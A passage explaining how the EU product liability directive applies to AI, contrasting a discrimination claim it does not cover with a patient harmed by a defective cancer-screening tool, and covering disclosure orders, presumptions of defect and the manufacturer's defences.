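The Portuguese graduate would get nothing under these rules. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, purely financial loss and discrimination don't by themselves create liability. She would need another legal basis, such as discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some fault-based AI claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

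Patients have more to gain. Suppose a hospital's AI tool fails to mark a visible cancer, the radiologist confirms the result, and the delay worsens the patient's illness. If the tool was defective, the manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have noticed the cancer. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

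Overseers can therefore share responsibility, but their mistakes don't defeat the patient's claim against the manufacturer. According to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that knows its tool misses a common type of cancer shouldn't expect to avoid liability by warning radiologists to be careful.

The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the connection between them. One missed cancer doesn't prove a defect, because even a very good tool misses some. Her lawyers would want to know whether the tool misses this type of cancer unusually often, and the manufacturer has that information.

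Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the patient presents a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would probably count as such rules once they apply, so an authority's finding that a tool breached Article 15 could also help an injured patient.

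If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that the product was likely defective, that the defect likely caused the harm, or both. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. It can also usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. That defence would be difficult to use for an error that a test on representative scans would have revealed.
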